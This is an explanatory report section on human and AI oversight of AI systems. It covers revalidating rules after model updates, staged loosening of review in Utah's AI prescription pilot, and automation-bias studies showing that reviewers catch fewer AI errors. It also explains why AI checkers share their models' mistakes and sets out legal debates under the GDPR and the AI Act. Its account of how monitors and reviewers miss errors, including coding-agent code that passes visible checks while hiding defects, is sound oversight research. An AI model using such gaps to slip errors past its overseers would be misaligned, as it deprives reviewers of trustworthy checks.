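A rule fits the version of the AI, the cases and the people it was tested with. Chatrath and colleagues set out what an organisation should redo when something changes. If the organisation changes only its target or its estimate of reviewers' accuracy, it can choose a new threshold from existing records. If it changes what counts as a right answer, it may be able to rescore the AI's saved work. If the AI, its tools or the kinds of cases change, the AI has to do the cases again and pass a new test. Anyone who adjusts a rule after seeing the held-out results also needs fresh cases to test it on.

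In their own results, GPT-5.4 passed on 39.2% of cases, its successor GPT-5.5 passed on 21.3%, and the later GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 32.5%. Some of this variation is noise from using a single target, but an organisation can't assume that each new version will need less review than the last.

A fixed threshold can fail without any change in accuracy. The Gemini models in the study gave 100% confidence scores on up to 73% of cases. If an update made another model do the same, far fewer cases would fall below the threshold. The hospital could detect this by tracking the share of cases that reach people, without knowing any correct answers. It would be harder to detect an update that created a new weakness, such as the one that made Waymo's cars drive past school buses.

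Rules also go out of date when models improve. If a new version were wrong on only 10% of type B scans, compared with the person's 15%, the old rule would add 10 errors for every 200 of these scans. The share of cases that only the person gets right can shrink quickly, as it did between the two models that van Noord and Voors tested on Dutch word puzzles.

If type B grew from 20% to 40% of the workload and the error rates stayed the same, the case-type rule would still send the right scans to people, but those readers would have twice as many to read, and total errors would rise from 50 to 75 in every 1,000. A confidence threshold chosen for the old mix might miss its overall target. Neither rule would reliably catch an unfamiliar kind of scan, such as one from a new machine, if it looked like type A and the AI was confident about it.

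Each new test also takes up people's time, so a hospital whose supplier updates the AI every month might prefer to skip some updates.

### Loosening review in stages

Another option is to have people review everything at first and less as evidence builds up. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne. Doctors' review has three stages, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The pilot also limits the types of case by accepting only adults, offering only treatments applied to the skin, and excluding severe acne, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026).

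ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the fullest account of the stages, based on the company's own description:

| Stage | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor checks every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor checks 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

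ASCO AI in Oncology describes one doctor in the first stage, daily checks in the second, and a weekly sample in the third. To move to the next stage, the company needs at least 95% agreement with doctors, no serious harm to any patient, and the state's written approval.

These conditions can detect common problems but not rare ones. If doctors agreed with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could be from about 2% to 11%. If none of 500 patients came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 0.6%. That rate may be acceptable for acne creams but would not be for drugs that can kill.

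Agreement also differs from accuracy. Doctors who approve a prescription the AI has already written may agree more often than they would if they had to choose a treatment themselves. It is hard to say whether 95% is a demanding standard without knowing how often two doctors independently choose the same treatment. To build a joint outcome table, doctors would have to prescribe for some of the same patients without seeing the AI's choice, and someone would have to judge both prescriptions.

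In the third stage, most of the sample is random instead of aimed at doubtful cases, so it could easily miss a rare fault. Checking every side effect helps only after a patient has had one, and it won't reveal a treatment that doesn't work.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state's contract with the company, lasts 12 months and requires all parties to sign any change to the safety protocol. ABC News lists the conditions for loosening review, and none of them returns the pilot to an earlier stage after a software update. If Nolla replaced its model during the third stage, the 95% agreement would have been measured on the old model.

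## Who catches an AI system's errors: human reviewers or other AI systems?

Automation bias may cause reviewers who see an AI's answer first, like the doctors in Utah's acne pilot, to catch fewer of its errors than people working alone.

### Why accuracy does not predict the catch rate

A reviewer's accuracy combines two results:

accuracy = AI accuracy × (share right when the AI is right) + AI error rate × catch rate

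If the AI is wrong on 2% of cases, a reviewer who approves everything is right 98% of the time but catches none of the errors. The rarer the AI's errors, the less useful the reviewer's accuracy is for estimating the share of errors they catch.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong:

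| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups' accuracies were within 3 percentage points of each other when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced. If only 2% of the suggestions had been wrong, these two groups would have had overall accuracies of about 82% and 79%, and a hospital could easily have missed the difference in how often they caught wrong suggestions.

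### What AI help did to the catch rate

Shi and colleagues measured this effect on a much larger scale. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Most of the questions resembled AI oversight work, such as deciding whether a model was lying or whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. For each question, they used the most common answer among three people as the human answer.

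Without help, people answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, and Anthropic's Sonnet model answered 65.3% correctly. Only the people were right on 12.7% of the questions, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have given an accuracy of 78.0%.

Other groups answered the same questions with one of two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the task into parts, filled in those it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

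| People's accuracy, without and with help | Sonnet's possible answers | Gemini's divided tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Where the AI was right | 76% → 84% | 78% → 89% |
| Where the AI was wrong (the catch rate) | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because people did better on the questions the AI got right and worse on those it got wrong. They also became worse at recognising detailed unsafe plans, one of the most important tasks. They recognised 89.7% of these plans without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's.

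Offering several answers did little to prevent this. On the lie-detection questions, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another of its answers was right, people who picked one of the listed answers chose the right one only 11% of the time, even though they couldn't see Sonnet's ranking. Gemini's method was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on questions about cultural knowledge it filled in 96% of the parts itself.

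These comparisons are observational, because Shi's team ran a separate study for each condition and has no record of assigning people at random. The groups may therefore have differed in other ways. The AI answers used for scoring weren't always the advice people saw. In two of the eight question sets, the scored model could search the web but the assistant could not, so some of the fall in the catch rate may come from worse advice instead of too much trust. Still, the catch rate fell by a similar amount with two models and two kinds of help, and the same pattern appeared in the mammogram experiment.

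Shi's team also tried combining the human and AI answers afterwards, for example by taking the answer given with more confidence. They tested 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and types of help. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test questions for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the human and AI results. Neither people's confidence nor the AI's separated right answers from wrong ones well. People who had Gemini's help also reported more confidence, so the rules selected their answers more often.

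In the head-scan example, the AI misreads 80 type B scans (patients who have had brain surgery), and a person working alone reads 55 of those correctly. If seeing the AI's answer reduced this catch rate by the same proportion as Sonnet's help did, the person would correct only about 31 errors, leaving 49 plus any the person introduced by changing correct answers. If the rate fell by the same number of percentage points instead, the person would correct about 42 and leave at least 38. Either result is worse than the 30 errors the person makes without the AI, so the hospital should hide the AI's answer from whoever reads these scans. On type A scans, where the AI is much more accurate than the person, deferring to it would mostly help.

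### Reviewers who did not notice

Doctors can miss even a steady decline in an AI's accuracy, which should be easier to catch than occasional mistakes. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told the physicians that the AI was 96% accurate, but had set its answers in advance so that it got steadily worse. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

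Half of the physicians, chosen at random, saw the AI's answer before listening. The others had to answer first and could then revise, which was meant to stop them from simply following the AI. The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong on every recording in the last block, so the physicians caught 58% of its errors there, while random guessing would have caught 50%.

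Having physicians give their own answer before seeing the AI's did not help. In the last block, these physicians were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their initial answers had not become significantly less accurate, so they were giving up correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. Their confidence in their initial answers still fell. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

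Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly, 18 said they had noticed a change. The physicians did no better when working with a good AI, scoring 81% in the first block, compared with the AI's 90%.

The study randomised only the timing of the advice. Every participant went through the blocks in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the decline. In the last block, the recordings didn't match the pictures of the sound shown with them, which could have confused participants or made them suspect that something was wrong. A real fault would probably be less extreme and so harder to notice.

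Programmers also miss errors when nothing signals a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each use an AI coding agent on six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed a visible check in two. In the other two, it passed the check but contained a hidden defect, such as billing code that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

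People fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results, or 39%. When they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so asking reviewers how sure they are would reveal very little about what they missed. Time was a better sign, as people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not, although fixing a defect itself takes time.

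### Why rare errors are missed

When an AI is nearly always right, careful checking seldom finds an error. If the AI is wrong on 1% of scans and a reviewer catches 30% of those errors, the reviewer checks about 333 scans for each error caught. At three minutes a scan, that is almost 17 hours of work.

In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, regular users of AI said they checked its work closely at first and stopped once it seemed reliable. The experiment suggests that this can happen quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This evidence is weak, because the 1 of 11 figure comes from six people and people fixed hidden defects about equally often before and after their first visible failure.

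Rarity doesn't always make people miss rare cases. In the study of galaxy images, people's accuracy fell on the common kind of galaxy instead. But those people were classifying images themselves, whereas someone reviewing an AI's answers can save time by agreeing, and is usually right to do so.

The volume of work makes the problem worse. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that AI can produce work for review faster than institutions can add reviewers, so reviewers have less time for each item and catch fewer errors. The number of errors that get through is:

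missed errors = cases × AI error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases with a 10% error rate, and reviewers catch 60% of its errors. They find 60 and miss 40. A better version has a 1% error rate, so the organisation gives it 10,000 cases, and reviewers now catch 30% of its errors. They find 30 and miss 70. The organisation records half as many errors as before, even though more go undetected.

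Naito's argument is theoretical and applies to places such as patent offices, where anyone can submit work. A hospital has more control over how many scans it takes, but it could still cut the time allowed for reviewing each one when it adopts the software.

### Strange errors can be easy to see but hard to foresee

Reviewers might easily spot an AI mistake that no person would make, such as a plan in which a cabbage eats a goat. But they might also miss such a mistake, because people check where they expect errors and have little experience of where AI systems make them.

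In the programming study, finding a hidden defect usually took two steps. The person had to think of a test that would expose the defect, and then recognise what the result meant. In the billing task, a useful test was to enter a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. People produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 of the 71 tasks, and they recognised the defect in 30 of those 35.

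Most people could see the error when they looked in the right place, but half of the time they never looked there. In 23 tasks they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. The rate at which people found defects ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task.

Knowing the subject seemed to help people foresee errors more than experience with AI did. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. How often people used AI agents made no measurable difference. People also improved after seeing which of their solutions had failed, fixing 28% of the defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second.

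Other research also suggests that people's expectations of where AI will fail are unreliable. Language models fail on some of the cases that people rate easiest, and students often misjudged an object detector's weaknesses. Expectations based on data can fail too. Shi and colleagues took rules from an earlier study about where people do better than AI, and had a language model use them to decide whether a person or the AI should answer each new question. According to these rules, for example, people are better at looking up facts and recognising emotional manipulation, and AI is better at checking long technical transcripts. On average, using the rules was about one percentage point less accurate than always using the AI. They improved accuracy by about 5 points on lie detection but reduced it by about 7 on cultural knowledge. With only eight sets of questions, the study could not have detected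 a small average benefit, but it does show that rules learned on one set of tasks can't be relied on for another.

### What might help reviewers

Giving reviewers the AI's evidence without its conclusion may work better than making them judge first. Shi and colleagues report that in a study by Jain and colleagues (2026), people checking facts were better at relying on the AI only when it was right if they saw search results and evidence but no verdict. A radiologist could see which areas of a scan the software had examined without being told what it had found.

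Explanations that come with a verdict are riskier. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which fluent explanations of wrong answers reduced diagnostic accuracy by about 21%. But physicians' accuracy held steady, and medical students deferred to the wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Experience also helped in the mammogram experiment, but even the most experienced radiologists there were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The two studies used different tasks, so a hospital can't assume that its senior doctors will resist bad advice.

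Organisations can also select reviewers by ability. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports on a face recognition study of nearly 4,000 people, whose skill varied widely. Its lead author, David Dobolyi, argues that organisations should measure how good a reviewer is, just as they would for an AI. But the people who scored highest also agreed most with the algorithms. If they also agree on wrong matches, they may not be the best at catching the algorithms' errors, which the study did not measure.

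A more direct approach is to plant wrong AI answers in the reviewers' normal workload and tell them afterwards which ones they missed. This would measure the catch rate under real conditions. It might also keep reviewers alert, since people in the programming study improved after feedback. But the planted errors would have to resemble the AI's real ones, and someone would have to make sure none reached a patient.

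### Using another AI as the checker

An AI checker doesn't get bored and can look at every case, but it isn't much use if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

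Shared mistakes affect how models judge each other. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for marking others. The judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

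*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar bias when judges marked written answers without an answer key. The study measured similarity with an extended form of error consistency that also considers which wrong answers two models give and the probability each model assigned to them. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Meta Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% compared with 41%).

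Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes. All of these models are now old, so the study can't show whether the trend has continued. If it has, today's models share even more of their errors.

Choosing a checker from a different company seems an obvious solution. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it with 15 openly available models that judged whether claims were true. The share of false claims that both models accept is:

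p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In their main comparison, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. For two invented models that each accept 20% of false claims, the formula gives:

| Pair of models | False claims that both accept |
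|---|---|
| Independent errors | 4.0% |
| Correlation of 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Correlation of 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Correlation of 0.36, but one model accepts only 10% | 6.3% |

Halving one model's error rate helps more than switching to a model from a different family. The measured benefit of switching was even smaller. In pairs of models from the same family, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% in pairs from different families. When the models' judgements were interpreted another way, pairs from different families did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. An organisation should therefore look for an accurate checker before considering its family.

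These figures come from *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's judgement from its internal activity instead of its written answer. When Gorbett and colleagues used the written answers, 13.3% of false claims got past both models, compared with 9.1% using the probes. The probes did better because they were more accurate, even though their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

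A checker can find some errors shared by two models even without knowing the correct answers. For example, it can ask both models whether 61 is larger than 72, and then whether 61 is smaller. If both models say yes to both questions, they must share an error. After adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, this check found 30% to 78% of the shared errors in written answers, depending on the dataset. It can't find an error when both models consistently give the wrong answer.

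Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector that took the claims both models accepted and ranked them by how likely they were to be false. Among the top tenth, 31% to 48% were false, compared with 5% to 18% in a random selection. A human reviewer could start with the top-ranked claims. However, the detector was much less reliable on types of data it had not been trained on.

### Comparing people with AI checkers

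Few studies test people and AI checkers on the same errors, but the results from Shi and colleagues allow a rough comparison. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors. Someone who always picked the right answer when at least one of two sources gave it would have been right on 78% to 79% of the test questions when choosing between people and one of the models, and on 75% when choosing between the two models.

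Combining the correlation of 0.60 with the two models' accuracies gives an estimate of how many of Sonnet's errors Gemini would get right:

| Who answers | Share of Sonnet's errors answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Three people without help | 36.7% |
| Gemini working separately | About 24% |
| Three people who see Sonnet's possible answers | 20.6% |

People were better checkers than a second model, but only when they worked without the AI's suggestions. After seeing the suggestions, they did about as well as the second model, at a much higher cost. The comparison is limited because the human figures are for a vote of three non-experts. All the questions were also chosen to be hard for AI, so the table may not apply to a system that is wrong on 2% of cases.

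Adding AI checkers gives less protection than it would if their errors were independent. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had three models from different companies forecast the outcomes of 568 events, and the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. With that correlation, averaging the three forecasts would remove only about 15% of the variance in their errors. If the correlation were 0.2, within the range Spiro gives for human forecasters, averaging three forecasts would remove 53%.

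The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how similar the models' reasoning is. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. The models were also from 2024 and 2025, but Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study of leading models with a similar result, in which nine AI judges provided only about as much independent information as two.

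### One error repeated across many users

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each receive one scan showing the same unusual kind of bleed. If a different radiologist reads each scan, and each independently has a 10% chance of missing the bleed, they will miss about 100 bleeds in total, and almost certainly between 70 and 130. If all the hospitals instead rely on the same AI, and there is a 10% chance that it can't recognise this kind of bleed, the average number missed is still 100, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000.

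A shared error also makes second opinions less useful. If two radiologists each missed a bleed 10% of the time and their errors were independent, both would miss it 1% of the time. If two hospitals used the same AI with that 10% miss rate, the second would repeat the first's error, so the chance of two misses would stay at 10% unless a person caught it.

Kim and colleagues simulated this kind of repetition in hiring. Twenty firms ranked the same applicants for the same job, and each interviewed its top quarter. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, every firm would have rejected the same applicant only about 0.3% of the time. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants were rejected by every firm. If all the firms had used one model, they would all have rejected the same 75%. Some of these rejections may have been correct, but an applicant whom the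 models wrongly rated low would not have got an interview at any of the firms.

Errors could also spread to people who consult the same AI before making their own judgements. Spiro compared an online community's forecasts from before and after ChatGPT's launch and found no clear sign of this. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect, and the forecasters were skilled and more accurate than the models.

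Repetition helps oversight in one way, by giving many people a chance to notice the same fault. If one reviewer at each of ten hospitals sees the error once and has an independent 30% chance of catching it, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them will. A single report could then lead to a correction everywhere.

This works only if reviewers report the error and someone compares the reports. A radiologist who sees one wrong answer may correct it and move on, as most of the physicians in the heart-sound study seem to have done without realising that the AI was failing. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to find such faults, because they can monitor results across many patients. The fault must also be reasonably visible. If the reviewers at each hospital had only an 8% chance of catching it, like the programmers with the hardest hidden defect,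 there would be a 43% chance that all ten hospitals missed it.

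## Should human oversight depend on error comparisons at all?

Under the cost rule for handing cases to people, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent errors, and the work is left to the AI where people would prevent too few. Some people accept this. Others object that certain errors are intolerable however rare, that people deserve a human decision even if it is less accurate, that weak oversight helps bad systems get adopted, or that tests miss the most important failures.

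### Only the results count

On one view, human oversight is justified only where it lowers total harm. Gaube and colleagues build this into their definition of oversight. The main argument is that a missed bleed on a head scan does the patient the same damage whether a person or an AI missed it. Anyone who prefers a less accurate arrangement on principle has to justify it to the patients it will harm.

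If Waymo's comparison with average human drivers is right, keeping its cars off the road until they never made an error that a person would have avoided could have led to about 55 more serious crashes. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) used simulations to compare releasing driverless cars in the United States once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in almost every scenario, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more. The result depends on the cars improving with use, and on early crashes not turning the public against them.

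But a total doesn't show who is harmed. In the head-scan example, moving every scan from the person to the AI reduces total errors, but the 800 ordinary patients go from 90 errors to 20, while the 200 who have had brain surgery go from 30 to 80. If the hospital can send the second group's scans to a person, doing so both lowers the total and protects those patients. If it has no one to read them, someone who counts only results has to accept 50 more errors in one group for 70 fewer in the other. The hospital could give extra weight to errors in the smaller group, but it can't determine by measurement how much weight to give.

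### Errors that a competent person would not make

Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, reject this kind of trade. In *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023), they point out that driverless cars could reduce deaths overall while shifting risk onto vulnerable people such as pedestrians. They propose that courts judge each crash separately, asking of any harm an automated vehicle causes what an attentive, unimpaired human driver would have done in the same situation. If the vehicle created more risk than that driver would have, the court would find liability, regardless of crashes avoided elsewhere. Courts already treat people this way, so a surgeon who leaves an instrument inside a patient can't escape liability by pointing to a thousand successful operations.

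Someone who counts only results would use the joint outcome table to weigh the 60 cases that only the person gets right against the 80 that only the AI gets right. Koopman and Widen would instead examine each of the 60 cases, and they would not accept the other 80 as an excuse for any of the AI's errors.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines the two approaches. The government must write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making the roads safer with them than without them. Only the second aim is about total harm. The first resembles the British legal test for careless driving, under which driving is careless if it falls below the level expected of a competent and careful driver. This first aim sets a stricter standard than Waymo's benchmark, which includes drunk and distracted drivers.

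Nobody records how often careful and competent drivers crash, so researchers have to model them. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2022) simulated real fatal crashes, replacing the driver who had to react to the danger with either a model of a sober driver who never looks away or Waymo's software. The modeled driver avoided 62.5% of the crashes, and the software avoided 75%. This answers part of the objection to Waymo's benchmark, although the company tested its own product. It doesn't fully answer Koopman and Widen, because software that avoids more crashes in total can still have some that an attentive driver would have avoided. The simulation also covers only fatal crashes, so it leaves out other errors, such as Waymo's cars passing school buses that a careful driver would have stopped for.

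How much harm this standard does depends on what happens when a system violates it. Suppose a driverless fleet causes 20 deaths that competent drivers would have avoided, and prevents 60 that competent drivers would have caused. Banning the fleet would result in 40 more deaths, and nobody would sue on behalf of the 60 because nobody could identify them. Koopman and Widen propose liability instead, which would let the company keep running the fleet while it fixes the cause of the 20 deaths. This removes much of the conflict between the standard and judging systems by their overall results.

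It also doesn't show whether a human overseer would have prevented any of the 20. A competent person who would avoid an error while driving may still miss it while watching a machine drive or answering its questions from another state, as Waymo's remote assistant did.

### When people are owed a human decision

Someone who is refused a loan may want to explain why their case is unusual, reach somebody who can make an exception, and know who is responsible for the refusal. They may want these things even if the decision was correct, and an accuracy figure doesn't measure whether they get them.

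Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked Greek teachers for comments after an experiment on AI grading. Of the teachers who expressed reservations, about three in four raised ethical concerns, mainly that AI can't take a pupil's circumstances into account. One asked how to grade a girl from Egypt who would be married off at 12 if she had to repeat a year. If a teacher raised her mark, a joint outcome table would count that as an error, because it compares every answer with a fixed reference. The teacher might say the error was in the reference. When a decision involves mercy or discretion, the table can count as errors the judgments people want a human to make.

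Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to human involvement in some decisions, whether or not an automated decision would be more accurate. An organisation may not make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on someone by automated means alone unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, put their own view and contest the decision. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Having a clerk who always follows the score may therefore not be enough to comply.

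The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 so that it is no longer a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected. An early draft from the member states appeared to drop the change (EDRi, *Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and negotiations on the final text come next (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

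Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is often mentioned alongside Article 22, but it works differently. It gives the affected person no right to a human decision. In the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
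- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. Their stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This is mostly the reasoning of people who judge oversight by its results, though fundamental rights cover more than errors. The article does not require a comparison with human accuracy.

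One paragraph sets a rule that applies regardless of how well the system performs. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But the rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate, and those are among the most likely uses of such systems.

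These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and exam marking, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

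A right to a human decision can harm the people it is meant to protect. If a benefits officer wrongly refuses 12% of valid claims and an AI wrongly refuses 10%, requiring the officer to decide means 20 more wrongful refusals in every 1,000 valid claims. The officer may also be too rushed to listen to claimants. The survey of patients with macular disease suggests that many people would not ask for a human decision.

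Much of the benefit of human decisions may be available without a person making every decision. An AI could decide first and a person could hear appeals, provided that claimants know they can appeal and are able to do so. Whoever is accountable for a decision doesn't have to make it, either. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, when a car is driving itself, a company must answer for how it drives, and the person in the driving seat is not criminally responsible for it. The case for a human decision is therefore strongest where someone has to weigh circumstances that the rules don't cover. It is weak for reading a head scan, where there is a fact to find and the patient mainly wants the correct answer.

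### When oversight makes a bad system acceptable

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and argued that they can make matters worse. Suppose a welfare office wants to use an algorithm that critics consider inaccurate. The office promises that a caseworker will check every decision, which weakens the critics' objection, and the algorithm goes into use. If the caseworker can't detect the algorithm's errors, claimants are still exposed to them, even though the promise helped get the algorithm adopted.

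The caseworker may also take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge the company, although accident investigators also criticised its safety practices. Gaube and colleagues describe the same danger as an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so.

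The problem could grow with AI agents. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents overload their users with permission requests until users stop reading what they approve, and that users' skills fade as those of plant operators did. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop, because developers may train later systems on approvals from people who had stopped paying attention. Their evidence comes mainly from research on older automation and from users' own accounts, so it supports the existence of the risk better than it shows how large the risk is.

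The AI Act tries to counter automation bias by making overseers aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on developers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a radiologist with 40 scans left at the end of a shift may know about automation bias but have no time to guard against it.

The experiment by Goulas and colleagues tested whether experts correct an obvious error. Each of 1,339 teachers saw one piece of student work with five answers, and a list told them which answers were right. Each also saw a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. In one version, four answers were right, so the fair grade was 8. In the other, only one was right and the fair grade was 2. The researchers randomly told teachers that either a colleague or an AI had suggested the 5, then asked for their own grade. A teacher who left the suggestion unchanged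 would be 3 points away from the fair grade. The averages were:

| Suggested grade | Points from the fair grade, "colleague" label | Points from the fair grade, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too generous (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Teachers corrected the harsh grade less when they thought it came from an AI. The gap was about 14% larger in the plain averages, and 22% larger after adjusting for differences such as teachers' region and subject. The label made no statistically significant difference for the generous grade. The label's effect on the harsh grade appeared mainly among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain.

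The researchers suggest that teachers left the AI's harsh grade unchanged because they thought the AI was competent. The data only partly support this explanation, since teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions.

The label mattered less than the errors that remained under either label. The average grade was still at least 1.4 points off, even though teachers could practically read the answer off the list. Some of that gap may not be a failure of oversight, because a teacher could reasonably give the five answers unequal weight or be kind to a weak student, and no real student's grade was at stake. Even so, the result supports Green's doubts about whether people can carry out oversight, since real errors rarely come with a list of what is wrong.

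The same figures also count against Green's argument. With the AI label, teachers reduced a 3-point error to 1.6 points when the grade was harsh and 1.8 when it was generous, so even poor oversight was much better for the student than none. Green's argument holds only if the school would not have adopted the AI grader without the promise of a teacher's check. In that case, the right comparison is with teachers who grade alone, but the experiment had no group that graded the same work without a suggestion.

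Green proposes conditions on using algorithms rather than simply removing the human. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. That evidence would have to include how often reviewers catch errors, so his proposal would make measuring errors more important.

### Failures that tests cannot measure

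A test predicts an AI system's error rate in use only if the test cases resemble the cases the system will handle. For some types of case, nobody can find out in advance how common they will be, how often the AI will fail on them, or both.

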